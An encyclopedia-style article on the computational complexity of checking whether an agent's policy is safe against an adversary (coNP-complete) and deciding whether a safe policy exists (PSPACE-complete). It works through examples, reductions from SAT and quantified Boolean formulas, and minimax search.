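# The computational complexity of checking and constructing safe AI policies against an adversary

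## Agents, adversaries and short descriptions of large environments

The computational complexity of safe policies, a topic in theoretical computer science, concerns how much computation it takes to guarantee that an agent never reaches an unsafe state. An agent is anything that chooses actions one after another, such as a robot, a trading program or a language model that operates a computer. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, and its environment is whatever it acts on. Because the agent never fully controls its environment, theorists who want a guarantee assume that an adversary with unlimited computing power makes every choice that the environment leaves open and tries to bring about an unsafe state.

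One problem is to check whether a given policy is safe against every adversary, and another is to decide from a description of the environment whether a safe policy exists. When the description is short and the interaction does not last too long, checking a policy is coNP-complete and deciding whether a safe one exists is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, checking is as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true for every assignment of its variables, and deciding existence is as hard as working out who wins a long game between two perfect players.

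The second question is the older one in this literature. In *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems*, Wooldridge (2000) asked whether it is possible to construct an agent that is sure to succeed at a given task in a given environment. He separated achievement tasks, where the agent must bring about one of a set of goal states, from maintenance tasks, such as safety, where it must stay out of a set of states. He proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete for both. In *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, Wooldridge and Dunne (2001) studied the companion problem of checking whether an existing agent will succeed.

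### States, actions and runs

The tidiest version of the model comes from Stewart, in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*. An environment has four parts:

- a finite set E of states, one of which, e0, is the start;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition rule τ, which takes the history so far and the agent's next action and returns the set of states that may follow;
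- a number b, the horizon, which caps the number of actions.

A run begins in e0. The agent picks an action, τ returns a set of states, the adversary picks one of them, and the agent moves again. The run ends when the agent has acted b times or τ returns the empty set. A history is the sequence of states and actions up to some point in a run. A policy assigns an action to each history. A policy is called memoryless (or "reactive" in the agent literature) if its action depends only on the current state.

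The policy is deterministic, so once it is fixed, its runs differ only in the adversary's choices. Some states are designated as bad, and a policy is safe if none of its runs contains a bad state. This definition doesn't involve probabilities, so a single bad run makes a policy unsafe, however unlikely the choices that produce it. Because the definition covers every possible sequence of choices, a policy's safety doesn't depend on whether the adversary knows the policy.

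The rule for when an agent may stop matters more for safety than for other tasks. Stewart's agents have a stop symbol, and an agent that could use it freely would be safe in nearly every environment, because it could stop before anything happened. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, prevent this by requiring an agent to keep acting as long as any action is available. An agent might also try to end the run by choosing an action that the environment does not permit, so for maintenance tasks they send every such move to a bad state. Where doing nothing is an option, the modeller lists it as an action, and the adversary can respond to it like any other.

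The rule τ is given as a program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or cube. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so Stewart attaches a clock. The description of τ consists of a program and a number k, and if the program has not halted within nᵏ + k steps on an input of length n, it counts as having rejected.

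Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Stewart defines that size as the sum of the number of states, the number of actions, the length of the program for τ, and b. The horizon contributes its numerical value, so a horizon of a million adds a million to the size, although it takes only seven digits to write. If only the digits counted, runs could be exponentially longer than the description of the environment, and the problems would become much harder. Stewart notes that without a horizon the problems become undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves them in every case.

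### A two-round game

A very small environment can show all the parts. The agent picks a bit x1, the adversary picks a bit y1, the agent picks x2, and the adversary picks y2. The run is safe if x2 equals y1 and at least one of x1 and y2 is 1.

In Stewart's format this game has two actions, 0 and 1, a horizon of 2, and four states: a start, a state 0, a state 1, and a bad state. The states 0 and 1 record the bit that the adversary has just picked. After the agent's first action, τ returns both 0 and 1, and the adversary is free to choose. After the second action the result depends on what happened earlier:

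| Agent's second bit | Agent's first bit | States that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| x2 differs from y1 | 0 or 1 | bad only |
| x2 equals y1 | 0 | bad (if y2 = 0) or 1 (if y2 = 1) |
| x2 equals y1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The policy that plays 1 both times has four runs, one for each pair of adversary bits. It is unsafe because in the two runs where the adversary opens with 0, the agent's second bit doesn't match y1 and the run ends in the bad state. Any policy that opens with 0 is also unsafe, since the adversary can finish with y2 = 0. Of the eight policies that behave differently from one another, the only safe one plays 1 and then copies y1. No pair of bits fixed in advance would work, because the agent has to see y1 before it chooses x2.

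### The two decision problems

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for every possible input. The two questions about safety become:

**Verification** is the problem of deciding whether a given policy is safe for a given environment and set of bad states. The policy is given either as a program with a clock or as a circuit.

**Synthesis.** The input is an environment and a set of bad states. Does a safe policy exist?

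Stewart calls the synthesis problem Maintenance Agent Design. Laurence and colleagues study nearly the same problem under the name Finite Maintenance Design, with the horizon set to the number of states times the number of actions. The search version of synthesis is to produce a safe policy if one exists.

In verification, the policy is part of the input, so its length counts towards the input size and the checker is allowed more time for a longer policy. In synthesis, the policy can be any function from histories to actions, including one too large for anyone to write down. Laurence and colleagues point out that the program for a successful agent may have to be exponentially long. Suppose the adversary has two options at every step and the horizon is 40. A policy must then specify an action for each of 2⁴⁰ − 1 histories, about a trillion, and in the worst case nothing shorter than a full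 table can describe it. A memoryless policy needs only one action per state. A "yes" to the synthesis problem means only that a safe policy exists, and that policy may be too large to store on a computer.

Other work on AI safety uses a simpler model with no sequence of moves. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), for example, defines a policy as a map from inputs to outputs and calls it perfectly safe if the output is harmless for every input. This is a single exchange in which the adversary supplies the input and the agent answers. Even this case includes the requirement that makes verification hard, namely that the policy be safe on every input. Synthesis gets most of its difficulty from the alternation of moves, since an early choice that looks harmless may leave the agent with no good reply in a later round.

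### Two ways to describe a large environment briefly

Both problems would be far easier if the environment were explicit, meaning that the input lists every state and transition and the next step depends only on the current state. Realistic environments have far too many states to list, so their descriptions have to be succinct, that is, short texts that each determine a very large object. The literature uses "succinct" in two senses that look quite different.

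The environments in the agent-design papers have few named states, and most of their complexity lies in the rule, which depends on the whole history. The two-round game, for example, has only four states, but what τ allows after the second action depends on x1. Stewart gives a more extreme construction, with three states and two actions, for an agent that must reach a goal. The states and actions mainly encode "left" and "right", and the rule treats the resulting string as a path through the tree of a branching computation's possible steps. The number of states is therefore almost no guide to how complicated such an environment is. The number of histories is the better measure, and it grows exponentially with the horizon.

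In the other sense, which is more familiar to engineers, a state is an assignment of values to many variables, and a circuit computes the next values from the present ones, the agent's action and some bits that the adversary supplies. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses this kind of description in its concrete example, an agent whose planning problem consists of a transition circuit over many hidden state variables. The number of states doubles with each added Boolean variable, so forty variables give 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², states. The circuit that updates them might have a few hundred gates, while a table of successors, at five bytes per state, would fill 5.5 terabytes for a single action and a single choice by the adversary.

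Over a polynomial horizon the two senses are equivalent, because a history is a short string. Each step adds one action and one state, which takes three bits if there are two actions and four states. A history of 100 steps then fits in 300 bits, even though there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible histories of that length.

A rule that reads the history can be turned into a circuit by using those 300 bits as the state variables and adding a step counter. A polynomial-time program on inputs of bounded length can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomial size, so the program for τ becomes part of the update circuit. The adversary inputs the name of the state it wants next. If τ permits that state, the circuit adds it to the record. Otherwise, the circuit substitutes the first state on the list that τ permits, or sets a flag marking the run as over if there is none.

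The translation in the other direction works by replay. Suppose the adversary supplies m bits to the circuit at each step. The new environment needs only a start state, the states 0 and 1, and a bad state. The adversary spells out its m bits one at a time, and the rule ignores the agent's actions in between. The agent spells out long actions in the same way. To determine the possible next states, the rule reruns the circuit from the beginning with the choices recorded in the history. After t steps of the original environment, this takes t evaluations of the circuit, which is still polynomial. If the recovered values describe a bad situation, the rule returns only the bad state.

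The agent now sees the adversary's individual bits, whereas before it may have seen only their effect on the variables. This gives it no advantage, because the variables' current values and the number of steps left determine everything that can still happen. Any safe policy that uses the extra information can therefore be replaced by a safe policy that doesn't.

The equivalence depends on the horizon. If runs could last 2ⁿ steps, a history would be exponentially long and would not fit in the circuit's n variables. Within a polynomial horizon, a hardness proof for one kind of description carries over to the other, so a proof can use whichever makes the argument simpler.

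### The complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of decision problems that can be solved within some resource limit. **P** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether any sequence of steps leads from the start to a bad state, given an explicit list of states and transitions. A program can mark the start, then every state one transition away, then every state two transitions away, and so on, without processing any state twice.

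**NP** contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a fast program can check. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. The formula is made of clauses that must all hold, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". Finding an assignment that works may take a long search, but the assignment itself is a proof that is quick to check. Lance Fortnow calls 3-SAT "the prototypical NP-complete problem" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

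In a **coNP** problem, every no-answer has a short proof. One example is deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that it is not a tautology, but no one knows of a kind of short proof that works for every tautology. Similarly, a single bad run is enough to prove that a policy is unsafe.

A problem in **Σ2P** is to decide whether there is a short object that passes a quick test against every short challenge. Laurence and colleagues give the example of a formula whose variables are split into two groups, X and Y. The problem is to decide whether X can be given values that make the formula true for all values of Y. This can be seen as a game in which the first player chooses all the values of X at once, and the opponent then chooses the values of Y.

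If the players take turns instead, and the number of turns may grow with the input, the problem belongs to **PSPACE**, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. In the two-round game, a small instance, the question is whether there is an x1 such that for every y1 there is an x2 such that for every y2 the two conditions hold. A game with 40 such turns has about 10¹² possible plays, but a program can examine them one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. PSPACE also arises in checking ordinary software against logical specifications. For the branching-time logic CTL, the check takes polynomial time when the input is an explicit graph of states. Lomuscio and Raimondi show in *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications* that the check is PSPACE-complete when the input is the short text of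 a concurrent program and the logic can also express what each agent knows.

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time program that turns each input of the first into an input of the second with the same answer. Any fast method for the second problem therefore gives a fast method for the first. For example, putting a "not" in front of a formula reduces the problem of recognizing tautologies to that of recognizing formulas with no satisfying assignment, because the original formula is a tautology exactly when the new one has no satisfying assignment.

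Reductions to safety questions take more work. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives one from Max-Cut, the problem of deciding whether a network's nodes can be split into two groups with at least k links between them. The reduction constructs a fixed policy and a range of possible models of its environment, and the policy fails under at least one of these models exactly when such a split exists. Because Max-Cut is NP-hard, finding a failure is NP-hard, and deciding whether the policy is safe is coNP-hard.

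In these labels, "hard" means that every problem in the class reduces to the one in question. A problem is **complete** for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. For example, 3-SAT is complete for NP, and the tautology problem is complete for coNP. A completeness result therefore gives both an upper bound on a problem's difficulty and a matching lower bound. The lower bound is only relative, because it shows that the problem is among the hardest in its class without showing that any problem in the class is hard in absolute terms.

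P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside Σ2P, which lies inside PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that all of these classes differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do, not even P and PSPACE, the smallest and largest. The 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026, the subject of Fortnow's post, runs faster than 2ᶜⁿ for every constant c > 0. It still takes more than polynomial time, so it leaves open whether P equals NP.

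A proof of P ≠ NP has to exclude infinitely many possible algorithms, and people sometimes cite this to explain why such a proof is hard to find. A reader's comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) objects that this cannot be the whole reason, since the simple proof that no program decides whether other programs halt also excludes infinitely many algorithms.

If P turned out to equal NP, coNP and Σ2P would also equal P, so verification would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Synthesis might still have none, because PSPACE could be larger than P. Both problems have polynomial-time algorithms if and only if P equals PSPACE.

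## Why checking a given policy is coNP-complete

Once the policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices left to make. It can work out in advance how the agent will respond to its moves, so a fixed list of moves does as well as a strategy that reacts to the agent. Verification is therefore a search for a list of moves that leads to a bad state, and the policy is safe exactly when no such list exists.

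Showing that this problem is coNP-complete takes two proofs, one that it belongs to coNP and one that it is coNP-hard.

### A failing run is a short proof

Suppose a policy is unsafe and someone knows a list of adversary moves that defeats it. Anyone who doubts this can replay the list. Starting from e0, the doubter repeats three operations until a bad state appears:

1. Run the policy on the history so far to find the agent's action.
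2. Run the rule τ to confirm that the next state on the list may follow.
3. Add the action and the state to the history.

The list contains at most b states, where b is the horizon, so the replay makes at most b calls to the policy and b calls to τ. Laurence and colleagues encode τ as a program that takes a history, an action and a candidate state, and returns only whether that state may follow, so the doubter doesn't have to list all the successors. Because b counts towards the input size at its numerical value, the whole replay takes polynomial time, and verification is in coNP.

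The exponent k in each program's clock must stay below a fixed bound that is the same for all programs. If k could grow with the input, a single call might take exponential time. Circuits don't need this condition, because evaluating a circuit takes a single pass through its gates.

In the two-round game, the agent fails if x2 differs from y1, or if x1 and y2 are both 0. Two policies fare as follows against the adversary's four possible plays:

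| Adversary's bits (y1, y2) | Play 1, then copy y1 | Play 1 both times |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x2 = 0, safe | x2 = 1, bad |
| 0, 1 | x2 = 0, safe | x2 = 1, bad |
| 1, 0 | x2 = 1, safe | x2 = 1, safe |
| 1, 1 | x2 = 1, safe | x2 = 1, safe |

The single bit y1 = 0 proves that playing 1 both times is unsafe. But to confirm that the copying policy is safe, a checker that relies on replay has to go through all four rows.

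Substituting each policy into the failure condition gives the same answers. With the copying policy, the condition becomes "y1 differs from y1, or 1 equals 0 and y2 equals 0", which no values of y1 and y2 satisfy. With the other policy, it simplifies to "y1 differs from 1", which y1 = 0 satisfies.

This substitution works for any policy and environment given as circuits. The formula contains b copies of both circuits, with each copy connected to the next, and requires a bad state to appear somewhere. Its satisfying assignments are exactly the failing runs, so the policy is safe if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. For a horizon of 20, a policy of 10,000 gates and an environment of 5,000 gates, the formula describes 300,000 gates, which takes about a million clauses at three or four short clauses per gate.

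### The cost of trying every adversary

The obvious way to verify a policy is to replay it against every possible list of the adversary's moves. If the adversary supplies 8 bits at each of 20 steps, a list that exposes an unsafe policy takes up only 20 bytes, but there are 2¹⁶⁰ (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸) possible lists. A computer that replayed 10¹⁸ lists per second would need about 4.6 × 10²² years to check them all, more than three trillion times the age of the universe.

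The exponent is the total number of bits the adversary supplies. The size of the policy affects only the time each run takes. If the adversary could act at only three of the 20 steps, there would be 2²⁴ lists, about 17 million, and a laptop could replay them all. Exhaustive checking takes polynomial time as long as the adversary's total number of bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size.

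Yao warns that checking whether a powerful AI system is safe could take longer than the age of the universe. This is clearly true of exhaustive replay of this kind, but not necessarily of other methods. Completeness implies only that no method runs in polynomial time on all inputs unless P equals NP.

A fast checker could also be used to find attacks quickly, even if it only output "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose it outputs "unsafe" for a policy in the 160-bit example. We can then change the environment so that the adversary's first bit must be 0 and run the checker again. If the policy is still unsafe, we keep the bit at 0, and otherwise we set it to 1. Repeating this for each remaining bit, while keeping the earlier bits fixed, gives all 160 bits of a failing run after 161 calls in total.

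### Hardness with the formula in the environment

The hardness proof starts from unsatisfiability, the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula is false under every assignment. The proof turns any formula over variables y1 to yn into an environment and a policy such that the policy is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

One way to prove hardness is to put the formula in the environment. The environment has three states, 0, 1 and bad, and starts in state 0. The only action is "wait", so the policy always waits. For the first n steps, τ permits both 0 and 1, so the adversary chooses a value for each variable. At step n + 1, τ evaluates the formula on the recorded bits and permits only the bad state if the formula is true, or only state 0 if it is false. A run therefore fails exactly when the adversary's choices satisfy the formula.

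Waiting is safe for the formula with the clauses "y1 or y2", "not y1 or y2", "y1 or not y2" and "not y1 or not y2", because each of the four assignments violates one clause. Without the last clause, the assignment y1 = y2 = 1 satisfies the formula, and the adversary wins by choosing 1 twice, after which τ leaves it only the bad state.

To build this environment, a program only has to copy the formula into the text of τ and set the horizon to n + 1. A polynomial-time checker for the policy "always wait" would therefore decide unsatisfiability in polynomial time.

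Stewart proves the same result more directly, without formulas. He starts from a nondeterministic Turing machine, a theoretical computer that may have two possible next steps at any moment. Two of his three states record whether the adversary chooses the left or right step, and the third marks a rejecting end. The run is safe for every choice exactly when all the machine's computations accept, and every problem in coNP has a machine of this kind. Stewart presents this as a theorem about synthesis with one action, but it also covers checking. An agent that has only one action and may not stop has only one policy, so a safe policy exists exactly when that one is safe.

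With two states instead of three, the problem is in P. One of the two states must be the bad one, since otherwise the answer is trivial. At every step, either τ permits the bad state and the adversary takes it, or at most one state remains and the adversary has no choice, so a single replay is enough to check the policy.

Verification is hard even when the environment's rule cannot be an arbitrary polynomial-time program. Stewart points out that his results still hold if the rule must run in linear time, and he asks what would happen if it could use only a logarithmic amount of memory. In the always-wait construction, the rule checks a list of clauses against recorded bits. This requires only a few pointers, one to the current clause and others to the bits it mentions, so the rule fits within logarithmic memory and verification remains coNP-hard.

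### Hardness with the formula in the policy

The same formula can be encoded in the agent instead. The environment again has the states 0, 1 and bad. If the agent plays 0, the adversary chooses 0 or 1 as the next state. If the agent plays 1, the next state is bad. This rule ignores the history, so the environment is explicit in the strictest sense, and it is the same for every formula.

The policy plays 0 for n steps while the adversary plays its bits. The policy then evaluates the formula on those bits and plays 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. As before, the policy is safe if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

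A policy of this kind may behave well on every history except the few that satisfy some condition, and that condition can be hard to trigger even for someone who can read the policy's code. For example, the policy might play 1, the bad action, only when a cryptographic hash of the adversary's bits equals a number written in its code. Finding bits that trigger the bad action then requires inverting the hash.

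Whether verification is easy therefore depends on both sides at once:

| | Policy lists one action per state | Policy is a program that reads the history |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit environment | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Succinct environment | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Verifying even a policy as simple as "always wait" is coNP-hard when the environment contains the formula. The problem remains coNP-hard when the environment is only two lines long but the policy contains the formula. When the policy and the environment are both explicit, the checker deletes every transition the policy never uses and tests whether a path of at most b steps leads from the start to a bad state, which is ordinary reachability.

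Checking a policy is hard even without noisy sensors or hidden information. In both constructions, the agent sees the complete history, and its actions always have the effects that the rule prescribes. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) reports a similar result for groups of agents: checking whether a given team will do its job is intractable even when the agents move and sense without error in a fully observable environment. The paper suggests mapping out which combinations of restrictions make the problem easy, partly with parameterized complexity, a method that measures how running time depends on separate features of the input. In the single-agent problem, one such feature is the adversary's total number of bits.

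Yao's single exchange is the policy-side construction with all n bits delivered together, and Yao states that verification is coNP-complete in this setting too. The reduction works if the agent's architecture can represent any formula by a policy not much larger than the formula. Yao's assumption of "finite-set expressiveness", the ability to fit any Boolean function on m given inputs, would not be enough on its own, because a checker could test the m listed inputs one at a time.

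Yao also claims that the result holds "even for non-zero error tolerances". Whether it does depends on what the tolerance measures. The paper defines a policy as ε-robustly safe if it avoids catastrophic outputs on every input x and on every input within distance ε of x. Since x already ranges over all inputs, the second condition adds no requirement, and the problem is the same as with no tolerance.

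The paper's "alignment error" can be the share of inputs on which the policy acts unsafely, and in that case the membership argument fails. One harmful input cannot refute the claim that this share is at most 1 percent. A direct refutation would have to list more than 2ⁿ/100 harmful inputs, far too many for a short proof. Nobody knows of another argument that would put the problem in coNP.

### When judging a run is itself hard

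In all these cases, one can quickly test whether a run has gone wrong, because the checker only compares each state with a list of bad ones. Other requirements are harder to check. Suppose a controller must always leave a chemical plant in a condition from which some sequence of 50 valve settings leads to a safe shutdown. Even after a run has finished, deciding whether such a sequence exists is an NP problem.

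A theorem by Wooldridge and Dunne describes how the difficulty of judging a run carries over to verification. It uses the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that continues the series from NP and coNP to Σ2P. A problem in ΣuP has u alternating blocks of choices, of which the first begins "there is". In ΠuP the first block begins "for every". Σ1P is therefore NP, Π1P is coNP, and both classes are simply P when u is 0. If the test for success is in ΣuP, verification is one level higher and on the other side of the ladder:

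| Difficulty of judging one run | Difficulty of verifying a policy |
|---|---|
| P | coNP-complete |
| NP | Π2P-complete |
| Σ2P | Π3P-complete |
| PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

Each entry on the right describes the problem when the test can be any test of the stated difficulty. Verification can be easier for particular tests.

The upper bounds follow from the logical form of the question. A policy succeeds if, for every list of adversary moves, the resulting run passes the test. In the chemical plant, this becomes "for every list of moves, there is a sequence of valve settings that shuts the plant down", which has the form of a Π2P problem.

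The hardness proof for the same class starts with a formula over two groups of variables, Y and Z. The adversary chooses the values of Y, and the run passes if some values of Z make the formula true. The policy only waits, so it succeeds exactly when every choice of values for Y has values for Z that make the formula true. Higher levels work the same way with more groups of variables.

If testing a single run is in PSPACE, the checker can test the runs one after another and reuse the same memory, so checking every run is also in PSPACE. Stewart's introduction groups agent verification with the PSPACE-complete problems, which is consistent with a PSPACE test. When the test is just a list of bad states, his theorem on agents with one action gives coNP.

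Verification stays in coNP even if the safety test itself begins with "for every". Suppose the agent writes a short program, and a run is safe only if the program leaks no password on any input. The policy is safe if, for every list of adversary moves and every input, no leak occurs. The two "for every" conditions merge into one, so a proof of failure consists of the adversary's moves and the input that causes the leak.

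The chemical plant has no such convenient proof. A list of moves may bring the plant into a dangerous condition, but it doesn't prove that no sequence of valve settings would shut the plant down. In general, proving that no such sequence exists is as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable.

### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

When bad states are easy to recognize, a failing run proves that the policy is unsafe, and anyone can check the proof by replaying the run. They don't need to trust whoever found it, or know whether it took months of testing or a lucky guess. The proof still depends on the model. If τ permits moves that the real environment would never make, the run shows a failure in the model but perhaps not in the real environment.

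A safe policy can also have a short proof. The copying policy in the two-round game is safe because x1 is always 1 and x2 always equals y1, and this argument covers all four runs. Listing every run would also prove a policy safe, but in the 160-bit example the list would have 2¹⁶⁰ entries. Nobody has found a format in which every safe policy has a proof of polynomial length that a fast program can check.

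Such a format would make NP equal to coNP. Given any unsatisfiable formula, one could build the environment for the policy "always wait", which would be safe there. The short proof of safety would also prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every problem in coNP would then have short proofs for its yes-answers and so belong to NP. Exchanging yes and no gives the reverse inclusion. Cryptology City's *Co-nondeterministic polynomial-time*, an online reference entry, gives the mirror-image result that an NP-complete problem belongs to coNP if and only if the two classes are equal.

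Most theorists expect that NP and coNP differ. A proof of this would also show that P and NP differ, since NP would equal coNP if P equalled NP. But P and NP differing may not imply that NP and coNP differ. If NP equalled coNP while P remained smaller, every safe policy would have a short proof of its safety, but finding that proof could still be intractable.

Some problems that look hard have short evidence for both yes-answers and no-answers. One is factoring, posed as the question "does this number have a prime factor below m?" The evidence for a yes-answer is the factor, and the evidence for a no-answer is the complete list of prime factors, which a checker can multiply together, test for primality and compare with m. According to Cryptology City, having short evidence for both answers is one reason to doubt that factoring is NP-complete. Restricted families of policies can also have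 short evidence for both answers, and a designer can choose a policy because its proof of safety is short.

For policies in general, if NP and coNP differ, no format for safety proofs gives every safe policy a proof of polynomial length. If an inspector receives neither a failing run nor a proof of safety, the policy may be safe but have no short proof, or it may be unsafe with a failing run that nobody has found.

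## Why deciding whether a safe policy exists is PSPACE-complete

Synthesis starts without a policy, so both sides make choices, taking turns. A safe policy exists if there is a first action such that, for every adversary reply, there is a second action such that, for every reply to that one, and so on up to the horizon, the run contains no bad state.

The order of the choices matters. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026), a report on a competition between programs that solve problems of this form, gives a small example, "for every a there is an x such that exactly one of the two is true". This is true because whoever picks x can pick the opposite of a. The reversed statement, "there is an x such that, for every a, exactly one of the two is true", is false because the same x would have to work for both values of a.

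In verification, a fixed list of adversary moves is enough to show that a policy is unsafe. In synthesis, showing that no safe policy exists requires a strategy for the adversary, with a reply to everything the agent might do. Suppose the agent picks a bit x, the adversary then picks a bit y, and the run is safe exactly when x = y. No policy is safe, because the adversary can always answer with the opposite bit. But no fixed choice of y defeats every policy, because the agent might pick the same bit.

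Such a strategy always exists when the agent has no safe policy. If no first action is good against every reply, then every first action has some reply that defeats it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. But the adversary's strategy can be as large as a policy. The policy that proves a yes answer to the synthesis problem and the strategy that proves a no answer may therefore both be exponentially large, and nobody knows a general way to replace either with a short proof.

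Wooldridge proved in 2000 that the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because a search can solve it using polynomial memory, and it is PSPACE-hard because logical formulas can be translated into environments.

### Searching the game with little memory

The search is called minimax, because it takes the best result over the agent's actions and the worst over the adversary's replies. It applies one procedure to a history h, beginning with the history that contains only the start state:

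1. If the last state of h is bad, return "no".
2. If h already contains b actions, or the environment permits no further action, return "yes".
3. Otherwise take the permitted actions one at a time. For each action, use τ to find the states that may follow, and apply the whole procedure to each of the longer histories that result. As soon as some action gets "yes" for all its replies, return "yes".
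4. If no action does, return "no".

In the two-round game, the run is safe if x2 equals y1 and at least one of x1 and y2 is 1. Suppose the search always tries 0 before 1. It begins with x1 = 0 and y1 = 0. If the agent plays x2 = 0, the adversary wins with y2 = 0, and if the agent plays x2 = 1, it fails to match y1. The reply y1 = 0 therefore defeats x1 = 0, and the search drops that opening without trying y1 = 1. It then tries x1 = 1, finds that x2 = 0 is safe after y1 = 0 and that x2 = 1 is safe after y1 = 1, and returns "yes" after examining seven of the 16 possible plays.

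The program stores only one history at a time, overwriting each finished branch with the next. If it goes through actions and states in a fixed order, the history also records the program's place in the search, since the current action at each step shows which actions it has already tried. The program needs about log |A| + log |E| bits for each step of the history, plus the workspace for one run of τ, which is polynomial because τ runs in polynomial time.

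If the horizon is 40 steps, with two actions and two possible replies at each step, the history fits in 80 bits, but there are 4⁴⁰ complete plays, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer that examined a billion plays per second would need about 38 million years to examine them all. Lengthening the horizon by one step adds two bits of memory and quadruples the time.

A program can need much more time than memory because it can reuse memory but not time. Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that any computation of t steps can be done with roughly √t memory, a theorem that *Year in Review 2025* (2025) ranks as the year's highlight in complexity theory. Proving that PSPACE is larger than P this way would require reducing the memory far below √t.

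Stewart uses a variant of the search that guesses one action at each of the agent's turns, without going back to try another, but still follows up every reply by the adversary. A safe policy exists exactly when some sequence of guesses succeeds. Real computers can't guess, but by Savitch's theorem they can solve the same problem without guessing if the memory is squared, which keeps it polynomial. Mennicke (2025) writes this as PSpace = NPSpace in the lecture slides *Complexity Theory*.

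*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses the same technique for agents that see only partial observations and must do well enough in each of several possible environments. A policy for such an agent may be too large to hold in memory, so the proof guesses it "action by action, in a depth-first fashion".

The program can guess the policy one action at a time because each history comes up only once in the search. After exploring what follows an action, it can discard that action because it will never need it again. This would fail for memoryless policies, which must choose the same action every time a state recurs.

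### Hardness from quantified formulas

A quantified Boolean formula is an ordinary logical formula with a prefix that introduces each variable by "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The two-round game corresponds to the formula

∃x1 ∀y1 ∃x2 ∀y2: (x2 ∨ ¬y1) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ y1) ∧ (x1 ∨ y2)

The first two clauses together require x2 to equal y1. The formula is true, and this tree proves it:

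```
x1 = 1
├── y1 = 0, then x2 = 0
│   ├── y2 = 0: all clauses hold
│   └── y2 = 1: all clauses hold
└── y1 = 1, then x2 = 1
    ├── y2 = 0: all clauses hold
    └── y2 = 1: all clauses hold
```

The tree represents a safe policy. It branches at the adversary's variables and gives a single value for each of the agent's. With n rounds, it would have 2ⁿ leaves.

The hardness proof turns any quantified formula into an environment. The first step is to make the prefix alternate strictly between ∃ and ∀, starting with ∃ and ending with ∀, by inserting variables that the formula never uses. Peyrer and Pulina's example ∀a ∃x, for instance, becomes ∃u ∀a ∃x ∀v. If the new prefix has n pairs of variables, the environment has these parts:

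- the states 0, 1 and bad, with 0 as the start;
- the actions 0 and 1;
- a horizon of n;
- a rule τ that permits both 0 and 1 after each of the first n − 1 actions.

After the last action, τ reads all the earlier values from the history and evaluates the formula with yn = 0 and with yn = 1. It permits state 0 if yn = 0 makes the formula true, state 1 if yn = 1 makes it true, and the bad state if either value makes it false.

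The agent's actions set the ∃ variables, and the adversary's replies set the ∀ variables. A policy chooses each x after seeing the earlier y's but before seeing the later ones, which matches the order of the quantifiers. A safe policy therefore exists if and only if the formula is true. Like the translation for verification, this one takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for synthesis would decide every quantified Boolean formula in polynomial time, and therefore every problem in PSPACE.

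### How a short game can settle a very long computation

A game of a few hundred moves can be as hard to solve as any computation that uses polynomial memory, even though such a computation may run for exponentially many steps. This is possible because the game can repeatedly split the computation at its halfway point.

A program with 100 bits of memory that is sure to halt can pass through up to 2¹⁰⁰ different memory contents, about 10³⁰, before it stops. Suppose the agent claims that the program, started with memory content C, ends up with content D within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The adversary doubts this, so the agent names the content M that it claims the memory has halfway through. The adversary then disputes either the stretch from C to M or the stretch from M to D, which leaves a claim about at most 2⁹⁹ steps. After 100 rounds of this, the claim covers a single step, which the environment's rule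 checks by running the program for one step.

If the original claim is true, the agent can win by naming the correct halfway content every time. If it is false, at least one of the two halves is false whatever M the agent names, and the adversary wins by always disputing a false half. In total, the agent names 100 memory contents of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits, and the adversary makes 100 choices. A game with about 10,000 moves can therefore determine the outcome of a computation of up to 10³⁰ steps.

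In general, a computation that uses s bits of memory can be turned into a game whose length is proportional to s². This is why deciding whether quantified formulas are true is PSPACE-hard. A synthesis problem may contain such a game, so an agent may have to know how a very long computation ends to pick a safe first action, even though every run in its environment is short.

### Real games written as formulas

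Many formulas in Peyrer and Pulina's competition come from games or synthesis. One family encodes Connect Four positions. Another encodes whether a player can score 100 points within n steps whatever the other players do, and its quantifier prefixes switch between ∃ and ∀ up to 72 times. With time limits of minutes per formula, solvers settled 143 of the 170 submitted Connect Four formulas and 115 of the 152 scoring formulas.

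A third family consists of 334 safety games, in which the task is to find a system that meets a behavioural specification. The solvers settled 311 of them and found that such a system exists in every case. However, the versions the organizers selected for the competition have only one change of quantifier, so they are much more like a Σ2P problem than a long game.

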